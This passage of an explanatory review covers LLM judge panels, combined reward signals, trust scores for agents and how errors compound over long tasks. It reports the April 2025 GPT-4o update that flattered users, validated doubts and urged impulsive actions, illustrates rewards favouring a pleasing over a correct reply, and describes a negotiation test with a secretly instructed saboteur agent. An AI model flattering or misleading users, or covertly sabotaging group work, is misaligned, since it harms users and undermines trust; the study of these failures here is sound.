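However, the panel is somewhat more useful to an operator who wants to know how divided people would be on a question than to one who wants a single verdict. Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. By this measure, the 32 judges were as informative as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were but not on their size, gave 4.2 to 6.5.

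Choosing members for their differences may help more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with weaker judges that made different mistakes. In all eight comparisons, some of these swaps raised the panel's accuracy, by up to 2.7 points. These gains may be overstated, because they chose and tested the panels on the same items.

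### Evidence in favour of panels

The best-known earlier study of panels, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), was more encouraging. It had three small models mark answers against a reference answer and compared their verdicts with those of human markers. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

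| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat the average judge, as Kohli says, and on two of the three datasets it also narrowly beat its best member. Its lead over GPT-4 is less informative, because telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

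The two studies are compatible. Adding a weaker judge lowers the panel's average competence but also gives it another chance to outvote individual mistakes, and either effect can be larger. The three small models were about equally good, so voting risked little compared with relying on the best one. On SNLI, Kohli's best judge scored 6.5 points higher than the panel, and adding the other eight mostly reduced the influence of its verdicts.

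Newer methods try to model the shared error. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and influences common to several judges, such as a liking for long answers. It estimates both from the pattern of scores, without needing correct answers. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. On the dataset with the largest improvement, its error was 26.8% below that of a majority vote, but only 9% below that of a plain average. One of its two versions was the most accurate on five of six classification and preference datasets, but neither version was consistently better than the other.

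To separate quality from the other influences, the method assumes by default that quality is whatever the judges' scores share most strongly. If all the judges responded more to length than to correctness, the method would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when this assumption is in doubt.

Afrin and Shihab prove that some such outside evidence is necessary. Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 7 points. The answer might deserve 8, in which case the judges are accurate, or it might deserve 5, in which case they all overrate it by about 3. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell the cases apart without an added assumption.

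A shared error does more harm when software picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, as it does when it retrieves only the top-rated memories. If the panel's average error has variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the score of the chosen candidate exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

where K is the number of candidates. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. For the best of 32 candidates, nine independent judges have a limit of 8.8 points. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, it rises to 17.8.

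Panels can still be worthwhile. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among a small model's 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average. No other method of combining scores tested, including *CARE*, was clearly better than the plain average, but the test was too small to rule out modest differences.

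### How a sum of rewards can favour the wrong answer

Judges on a panel all try to measure the same thing. Developers also combine scores that measure different things, such as accuracy, safety and user satisfaction, into one reward, the number that training or selection then favours. The usual combination is a weighted sum, and its bias is the weighted sum of the biases of its parts:

total bias = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

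Biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions and have suitable weights. A bias in one signal alone simply passes into the total.

Suppose that a customer asks the invoice agent to apply a discount that has expired. The agent can explain this or give in and apply the discount anyway. Each reply receives three scores between 0 and 1:

| Signal | Correct reply | Pleasing reply |
|---|---|---|
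| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| User rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Friendliness | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.8 on the user rating, the correct reply wins by 1.22 to 1.02. If the weight on the user rating rises to 1.5, the pleasing reply wins by 1.65 to 1.50. The order changes when that weight passes 1.2, although neither reply has changed and no score has become less accurate.

Two additions that are harmless separately can also reverse the ranking when combined. Accuracy plus friendliness, again with weights of 1 and 0.8, gives the correct reply 1.30 and the pleasing reply 1.02. Adding the user rating as well, also at a weight of 0.8, gives the correct reply 1.62 and the pleasing reply 1.74. A developer who tests each addition only against the original reward would miss the reversal.

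An average over tasks can hide the result. Suppose customers are mistaken in 5% of requests, and the old agent handled 90% of requests correctly whether or not the customer was mistaken. A new version handles 93% of ordinary requests correctly but only 50% of those where the customer is mistaken. Its overall score is 0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 50 = 90.9%, slightly higher than before. The 40-point drop shows up only if each kind of request is scored separately.

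### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which combined rewards appear to have failed in this way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

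OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, after initial training, the company uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include ratings of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

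According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. It also says stored information about a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

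This account fits the example of the two additions, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not publish the weights or a comparison of versions trained with and without the new signal, so the share of the change that came from user ratings is unknown.

This update trained the bias into the model itself, so the tendency was present whatever the context contained. A misleading memory, by contrast, affects an agent only when the software retrieves it. Context still mattered somewhat, since OpenAI says the revised system prompt reduced much of the harm before the company restored the old model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training methods and system prompts.

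The checks before release shared a weakness with the reward. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and usage. These users seemed to like the model. But if people tend to reward agreeable answers, a model that training has made too agreeable will pass a test based on their ratings. The company's standard offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were favourable.

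OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. This sets a minimum requirement instead of adding each score to a total, so higher user ratings cannot offset a failure. In the invoice example, a rule that rejects any reply scoring below 0.5 for accuracy would exclude the pleasing reply, however the rewards were weighted. Such a rule works only if someone measures the failure, and OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process only after the rollback.

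## How do agents turn past successes and failures into trust?

Even a fair score for one night's work is weak evidence of which tool or agent to rely on tomorrow. Deciding that takes a record of many nights and a way to weigh it. Some systems put the record into the context and let the language model weigh it. Others calculate a trust score, a number that summarises how reliable an agent, tool or source has been, and use it to choose among them or to weight their answers. Both methods can go wrong even when every entry in the record is correct.

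### How models weigh a record of outcomes

Agents often give too much weight to the latest outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times, in one of four tasks. After each choice, they saw what both options had given. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1. The models chose the risky option in 74–90% of rounds, depending on the model and the format of the history, and people chose it in 71%.

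These averages are similar, but the choices behind them differ. Horowitz and Plonsky compared the models' and people's choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. Across the four tasks, the models made the same choice as this player 78–91% of the time, and people did so 67% of the time. After the risky option lost 10 points, the models avoided it for one round and then mostly returned to it. People were most likely to choose it three rounds after the loss, and then slowly became less likely to. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, sometimes to the option that had just lost. Because the rounds were independent, there was no reason to give the most recent one more weight than any other.

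Models in other experiments hardly reacted to failure. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 through 200 games of 100 choices between two planets, each of which held gold a quarter of the time. At temperature zero, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times in 90–97% of games, and they switched after only 3–9% of failures.

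Sticking with one of two equally good options doesn't reduce the expected reward. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in 95–98% of rounds. But the better planet was also named first, and the models nearly always tried the first-named planet first, so the result doesn't show how they would recover from a bad first choice. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning.

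The two findings are compatible because the models received different feedback. A model that sees both payoffs can always choose whichever option just had the higher payoff, while one that sees only the payoff of its own choice gets no new evidence in favour of the alternative.

### Good news and bad news

A model can also weigh successes and failures unequally. Psychologists often describe learning from outcomes with the rule

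new expectation = old expectation + α · (outcome − old expectation)

where the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the expectation. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted this rule to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in a game with slot machines. The best fit had a rate of 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an expectation of 0.5 would rise to 0.94 after a win but fall only to 0.45 after a loss.

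Over many rounds, the average expectation for a machine that pays with probability p settles at

p · α₊ / (p · α₊ + (1 − p) · α₋)

With the fitted rates, a machine that pays 25% of the time seems to pay 74% of the time, and one that pays 75% seems to pay 96%. The better machine still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 22, so a little noise can reverse the ranking.

The asymmetry reversed for the machine the model had not chosen, and it vanished when the prompt presented the choices as someone else's. The model therefore gave most weight to results that confirmed its own decisions. Separate learners that Schubert and colleagues trained to earn as much as possible in these games developed the same pattern. Unequal weighting may be a good way to earn rewards, even though it gives poor estimates of reliability.

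More recent work suggests that the direction varies between models. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes when judging probabilities, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet leaned towards bad ones. That benchmark tests forecasts, not learning from feedback. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested learning and found that three models tried other options much more often when all rewards were negative than when all were positive, although the gaps between the options were the same. Recording outcomes as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 may therefore change how readily an agent tries alternatives.

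### Options that the agent never tries

An option's name can stop an agent from collecting evidence about the other options. Austin and colleagues offered models three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. They measured the points a model missed as a share of the most it could have missed, so 100% means the model took the worst option every time and never learned what the others gave. With random codes as names, Qwen3-32B missed 15–16%, about the same as a standard algorithm. When they named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen3-32B missed 71–90%, OLMo-3.1 32B missed 79–100%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed 17–27%.

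Small models often stop trying new options early, even when the options have neutral names. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 ten buttons to choose from over 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, tried four of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones each tried 6.5. Without it, all three models tried only about 2.5 each.

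Small and large models settled on an action for different reasons. When Schmied and colleagues filled the context with repetitions of one action, the smallest model copied the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, which resembles experience-following. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it mostly chose the best action it had seen so far, so it still left better ones undiscovered.

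Training on rewards has had mixed effects. Schmied and colleagues found that it increased exploration. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training improved average results, but the trained agents chose the best option either almost always or very rarely. The average score can therefore improve even if there are more cases in which an agent never finds the best option. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model exploring three environments freely reached an average of 28.5% of the checkpoints before training on task rewards and 18.8% afterwards.

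### Two formulas for a trust score

Software can take the weighing away from the model. One common trust score is a moving average:

new trust = α · latest outcome + (1 − α) · old trust

Here a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The weight of each result shrinks by the same factor with every later run, which makes sense if reliability drifts and old results gradually lose their value. The other common score counts all results equally:

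trust = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This is the right estimate if the agent's reliability never changes, the outcomes are independent, and every reliability between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. A new agent scores 1/2, and its first result moves the score to 2/3 if it succeeds or 1/3 if it fails. Both formulas also assume that the outcomes are marked correctly and the tasks are comparable. If an operator sends the hardest cases to its best agent, that agent's score will fall.

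The kind of error in a trust score depends on how much weight recent results get. Suppose an agent has a trust score of about 0.90, and the software will replace the agent with a rival if the score drops below 0.70.

| Formula | Score after one failure | Failures in a row before replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Moving average, α = 0.02 | 0.88 | 13 |
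| Counting, after 180 successes in 200 runs | 0.89 | 57 |

With α = 0.5, the software overreacts: a 90% reliable agent fails one run in ten, and the software would drop it after any one of those failures. With α = 0.02, the software reacts too slowly, and an agent that has broken down completely stays in use for 13 runs. The counting formula reacts more slowly as the record grows, because each new result is a smaller share of the whole. An α of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise, since a working agent has only a one in a thousand chance of failing three given runs in a row.

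Chergui and colleagues suggest combining several moving averages with different values of α, and reacting strongly only when a statistical test indicates a real change. Such a test needs several results before it can detect anything, so it reduces false alarms but adds some delay.

### Lock-in after a bad start

A correctly calculated score can still keep the software from using the better agent. Suppose that agent A is 90% reliable and agent B is 70% reliable. The software tries each once, and by chance A fails and B succeeds. The counting formula now gives A a score of 1/3 and B a score of 2/3. From then on, the software always uses the agent with the higher score, which is now B.

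A's score cannot change while A has no work, so the software returns to A only if B's score falls to 1/3. The quickest way is three failures in a row, which would bring B to (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/3 and has a probability of 0.3³ = 2.7%. Slower routes add a little. Each failure takes B one step closer to the threshold, and each success takes it two steps further away. Let x be the chance that B ever gets one step closer than it is now. Either the next run fails, or it succeeds and leaves three steps to make up:

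x = 0.3 + 0.7x³

The solution below 1 is x = 0.324. B starts three steps away, so the chance of ever returning to A is x³ = 0.034, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, B keeps the work for good and fails 20 more tasks per hundred than A would have.

This error comes from missing data on A. B's score is accurate and approaches 0.70, but A's rests on a single run because the software stopped collecting results for A, and more runs of B cannot correct it. Underrating an agent is also more likely to persist than overrating one. The software uses an overrated agent more, so new results soon correct the score, but it stops using an underrated agent and gets no results that could correct the mistake.

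Occasional exploration supplies the missing data. If the software sends 5% of tasks to the agent with the lower score, A gets four tasks in about 80. There is a 66% chance that A succeeds at all four, which raises its score to 5/7 = 0.71, above B's long-run score. The software then favors A and sends 5% of tasks to B, which causes one extra failure per hundred tasks for as long as the exploration continues.

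That is small compared with the 20 extra failures from a lock-in, but this bad start occurs only 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7), so it adds an average of about 1.4 failures per hundred tasks. Other starts can also end in lock-in and raise this average somewhat. A constant 5% exploration rate therefore reduces failures only slightly on average in this example, and its main benefit is to prevent the rare long runs with the worse agent. Exploration causes fewer failures if the software reduces it as evidence accumulates, as algorithms do when they give a bonus to rarely tried options. Those failures also matter less if the trials use tasks on which a failure does little harm.

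Language-model agents that choose their own partners can commit to one early and stay with it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing between the same two peers each time, in each of 30 separate runs. In most runs, the agent committed to one peer within the first few rounds, so it picked the better peer either nearly every time or almost never. A standard exploration algorithm mostly settled on the better peer.

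### Trust carried over from other tasks and sources

With little evidence about an agent on one task, it is tempting to borrow evidence from another. Chergui and colleagues describe the risk, the halo effect, with a rule for trust on task j after a success on task i:

new trust on j = old trust on j + η · ρᵢⱼ

The step size is η, and ρᵢⱼ is the assumed similarity of the two tasks. Suppose that trust in an agent's ability to control network delays starts at 0.5 and η is 0.05. If the agent succeeds ten times at saving energy and the assumed similarity is 0.8, trust in its ability to control delays rises to 0.9, even though the agent has never attempted that task. With a similarity of 0.1, trust would rise only to 0.55. As written, the rule subtracts nothing after a failure, so trust never falls.

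The proposed remedy is to keep a separate score for each kind of task and let trust carry over from one kind to another only after a statistical test confirms that success on the first predicts success on the second. Each score then rests on fewer runs, so an unlucky start is more likely to matter. Twenty runs split evenly over four kinds of task, for example, leave five for each score.

Deference to a credentialed source has a similar form. The agent combines the source's report with its own measurement:

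estimate = τ · source + (1 − τ) · local measurement

Suppose that a vendor's report puts the load on a radio cell at 40% and the local counters show 80%. With a trust τ of 0.9, the agent works with a figure of 44%. If the vendor's reports typically err by 10 points and the local counters by 5, independently, the most accurate combination has a τ of 0.2 and gives 72%. Deferring to the vendor is an error here because τ reflects its standing and not its record. (Credentials also made wrong majorities more persuasive in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues.)

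To base trust on the record, Chergui and colleagues propose recalculating it from each source's recent performance:

τ for source s = exp(α · performance of s) / sum of exp(α · performance) over all sources

With α = 10 and recent accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, the two sources get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between the accuracies. The formula can therefore rank sources, but it cannot show when none of them deserves trust. A comparison with an independent simulation, which the paper also recommends, could show this. Neither of the paper's two experiments tested these trust rules.

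### Reputation in group decisions

Marketplaces and registries for agents have started to collect ratings, and a group of agents can use these ratings to decide whose answer counts most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MiniRep* that this may mislead the group, because an agent that did well on past tasks can be wrong on the present one, and its reputation then gives the mistake extra weight. For example, if three agents with a weight of 0.9 each agree on a wrong answer and seven with a weight of 0.35 each agree on the right one, the wrong answer wins by 2.70 to 2.45.

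*MiniRep* therefore judges each current answer as well as the agent's history. It measures how much the answers agree, has a small language model check their content, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. The experiments compared it with plain voting and older reputation systems on 100 tasks from each of three datasets, using groups of ten agents. The table shows results from the runs in which every agent was honest.

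| Task and measure | Best alternative | *MiniRep* |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% (plain majority) | 66.75% |
| Programming, solved at first attempt | 79.50% (plain majority) | 77.75% |
| Naming emotions, exact match | 21.50% (counting formula) | 21.75% |
| Naming emotions, partial credit | 36.42% (plain majority) | 34.42% |

A plain majority vote was the best alternative on three of the four measures, so weighting honest agents by their past results brought little or nothing. *MiniRep* clearly did better only in mathematics, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of reputation on that gain from the effect of checking the current answers. When up to three agents gave wrong answers on purpose, its lead in mathematics was about the same (61.95% against 54.37%). Zhang and colleagues designed the system for debates, but these tests used stored answers with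 no rounds of discussion.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests trust scores more directly. Five agents negotiated over 20 different projects in a row, with up to 15 proposals for each. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had secret instructions to prevent any deal, but every project had at least one deal that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents.

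After each project, the honest agents updated their trust in the others by one of three methods. In the first, the model counted good and bad observations, and software applied the counting formula, gradually discounting old evidence. In the second, the model scored five set behaviours, and in the third it chose its own criteria. The second and third methods updated trust using a moving average that gave the old value 70% of the weight. By the fifth project, agents in the groups with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments.

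The table shows the share of projects that ended in a deal. The ranges cover the three methods. Agents had instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

| What the honest agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
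| Scores only | 47.0–53.0% | 41.0–46.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Scores with instructions | 45.0–50.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Random scores with instructions | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| A fixed score of 0.5 with instructions | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |

Scores alone brought no significant gain in any group. When scores came with instructions, the deal rate for Grok agents was up to 23 points higher than without scores. Part of this gain could come from the instructions themselves, since Grok agents with random scores also had a deal rate ten points higher in the easier setting, although that difference may be chance. But in the same setting, real scores based on the model's own criteria led to a higher deal rate than random ones, by 13 points for Grok and 19 for Gemini, and neither difference is likely to be chance.

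To separate the quality of the scores from their use, the experimenters replayed the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and added only the instructions. In groups with one hard bargainer, the deal rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The original scores were already good enough to support more deals, but the agents had not acted on them. A deal failed if even one honest agent refused along with the saboteur, and some honest agents refused acceptable offers because they expected the saboteur to block them anyway.

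The scores also had errors, because the method did not reliably distinguish tough negotiators from dishonest ones. When Gemini agents used the five set behaviours, only 27–30% of their votes on distrusted proposers were about the saboteur, and most of the rest were about honest agents who bargained hard.

### Proposed reputation systems

In these negotiations, agents could read everything that the others had said. A marketplace may have only complaints, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, take as the starting point for a proposed penalty rule. In their model, a seller's reputation recovers by a share ρ of the distance to 1 in each round and falls by c times the complaint rate. Satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, at a rate p, so an honest seller's reputation settles at

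1 − c · p / ρ

With c = 1, p = 5% and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.75, and no amount of honest trading will raise it.

A high reputation causes the opposite error. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less, so the same false claim draws fewer complaints. This leaves too little data on the agent with the high score, whereas the lock-in example had too little on the agent with the low score. Yang and colleagues propose a rule that ignores complaints up to roughly the expected rate of mistakes and punishes the excess more severely the higher the seller's reputation, up to 4.6 times as severely at the top. In simulations with language-model merchants, it gave the best combined results for buyers and honest sellers of all the policies compared. They had to assume how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, so a real market might need different settings.

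Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that assigns tasks based on agents' reputation, skill match and current workload. It stores reputations on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, which protects ratings from tampering but does not ensure they are correct. In a 50-round simulation with GPT-4 agents, task completion improved and the agents came to specialise. Qi and colleagues count the specialisation as a success, but it would look much the same if agents were locked into the tasks at which they happened to succeed early. Including workload may reduce this risk somewhat, because tasks go to other agents when the top-ranked one is busy.

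## When does a small bias grow over repeated decisions, and when does it die out?

Software that locks in the worse of two agents makes the same mistake every day, but the mistake does not get bigger. Other errors do grow as an agent works, and engineers often say that they "compound". The word covers three different processes:

- Independent mistakes pile up. If the invoice agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, a batch of 100 will probably contain a mistake, although no mistake affects another.
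- The agent reuses a wrong result. It works out the wrong tax rate once, and every later invoice is wrong even though the arithmetic on each is right.
- A bias feeds itself. The agent reads its own careless records and becomes more likely to write another.

All three make long tasks fail more often than short ones, but only a bias that reinforces itself makes the agent more likely to make errors as the task continues.

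### Independent mistakes

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success after t steps is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy this is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Success falls to one half at

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stress the encouraging side of this formula. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one.

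The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents break all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that improve the outcome. An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes gets about as far at 99% accuracy as one without repairs at 99.9%. Mistakes that cluster in certain tasks also reduce the success rate less than the formula predicts. If half the tasks are easy (100% accuracy per step) and half are harder (98%), the average is still 99%, but 62% of the 69-step tasks succeed instead of 50%.

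A falling success rate is not evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the success rate declines whether the error rate is constant or rising. A more informative plot shows the chance of an error at each step among runs that have had none so far. If errors are independent and all runs are equally hard, that line is flat.

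### One wrong result, used many times

Serval's own experiment shows how much damage a single mistake can do. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model answering without extended reasoning, received 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers, with its earlier answers still in the context. It never got the count wrong in the 8,000 steps.

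The software then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The chance of a first slip was only about 1 in 140 at each step, but 63% of all lines carried a wrong count because the model usually went on counting from its own wrong number. The irrelevant text affected the sums much less, if at all.

To test this persistence directly, Serval removed the irrelevant text and, at about step 100, changed the count in the model's latest answer so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

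Reminders also countered the effect of the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in none with a correct reminder before every record, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length. It is unclear whether one reminder would be enough. Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder after their first error, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from software that had access to the correct count, and a deployed agent may not have such software.

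Useful text can do the same harm as irrelevant text. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise repeated records, but it also made the count wrong in all 20 runs. A memory system that adds text before each message could likewise improve one part of a task and damage another. These results come from one small model and one very simple task, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

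Stronger models also reuse wrong results in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks built from public notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each. Later requests build on earlier ones. One asks the agent to return to the scores it calculated 12 requests earlier, before it applied a penalty. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. The models' average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last.

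Xu and colleagues had a coding agent sort the failures by cause and checked a sample by hand. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of failures. In the largest group, the agent handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Xu and colleagues call these "cascade errors", but they involve one agent, not several copying each other's choices. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which left them fewer chances to notice an early mistake.

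The 47-point fall reflects both reuse and the greater difficulty of later requests, which depended on more earlier results and more often asked the agent to undo or combine them. Those requests would have been harder even if the agent had made no earlier mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In more than 3,100 runs, faulty plans and forgotten constraints became the dominant causes of failure as tasks got longer. The accumulation of earlier errors was only one of the paper's seven categories of failure.

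### A formula for bias that feeds itself

The planted error in the ledger stayed at ten. Whether an error shrinks, stays or grows depends on how much of it passes into the next decision. A simple formula illustrates this:

b(t+1) = g · b(t) + d

Here b(t) is the bias at decision t, and d is the new bias added at each decision, for example by a slanted instruction. The loop gain, g, is the share of the current bias that the agent carries into its next decision. In the ledger, g was 1 for the planted error, and the repeated reminder brought it close to 0.

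The table shows the bias for an agent that starts with none and picks up 0.02 at every step.

| Loop gain g | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 23.3 | Grows faster and faster |

When g is between 0 and 1, the bias settles at d/(1 − g). A one-time bias dies out, and at g = 0.8 half of it is gone after about three steps. When g is above 1, even a tiny bias grows. A short test may not show whether a loop will settle, because after ten steps a loop that will (g = 0.95) looks much like one that will not (g = 1).

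If b is a shift in a probability, it cannot reach 23.3, because such a shift cannot exceed 1. In real loops, bias stops growing when it reaches a limit. An invoice agent that already picks the worse tool every night cannot pick it more often, and a context with room for five records can hold at most five misleading ones. The agent has not recovered when growth stops this way, because the bias is still at its limit.

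A mistake in a memory store tends to die out if each wrong record leads to fewer than one new wrong record on average, and to spread if it leads to more than one. Suppose an agent retrieves each wrong record ten times before the record drops out of use, and copies the mistake into a new record 5% of the time. Each wrong record then produces 0.5 new ones on average, so one initial mistake leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 wrong records in total. If five agents share the store and each retrieves the record ten times, each wrong record produces 2.5 new ones on average, and the number grows until something limits it. A check that rejects 80% of wrong results before storage brings the average back to 0.5.

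By the same count, inflated grades also raise the gain if they make wrong records more likely to come up in a search. So does rewriting lessons from runs that followed a bad lesson, which preserves the mistake even after an engineer has deleted the original. Evidence that does not depend on the agent's earlier output, such as a complete run log, a test or a customer's correction, lowers the gain. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) goes further and argues that a model can correct itself only through the feedback that the surrounding software builds. That is a little too strong, since some models do recheck earlier work in their context, but it usefully places responsibility for correction on the design of that software.

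Asadolahi and colleagues' test of a database agent allows a rough estimate of the gain. The agent failed 29 percentage points more often when all the records it retrieved were mistakes marked as correct than when none were. If failures rise in a straight line between these two cases, a rise of 10 percentage points in such records causes at most 2.9 points more failures, so the gain is at most about 0.3. It is lower if hard questions explain part of the difference. With a gain this small, the total error settles quickly, at no more than about 1.4 times the new error added in each round.

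A restart is the crudest way to cut the gain, and it discards correct work along with errors. When Xu and colleagues cleared all the variables and intermediate results once mid-task, agents that had been doing badly did slightly better and those that had been doing well did much worse. Part of this pattern may be an artefact. They sorted the tasks by accuracy without a reset and then measured the change from that same figure, so runs that had gone badly by chance would tend to improve on any second attempt.

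Error can be large even when the gain is low, because random mistakes also add up. If each step adds a random deviation of typical size 0.02 and g is 1, the typical total after 100 steps is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. Deviations of 0.02 that all went in the same direction would total 2. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of connecting agents. A simple chain had the lowest calculated growth factor but the largest error, mostly because of random deviations by individual agents, which the growth factor does not include.

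### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether errors lead to more errors. The prompt listed 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most 95.5% per step, so it must have fallen after the first step.

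The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

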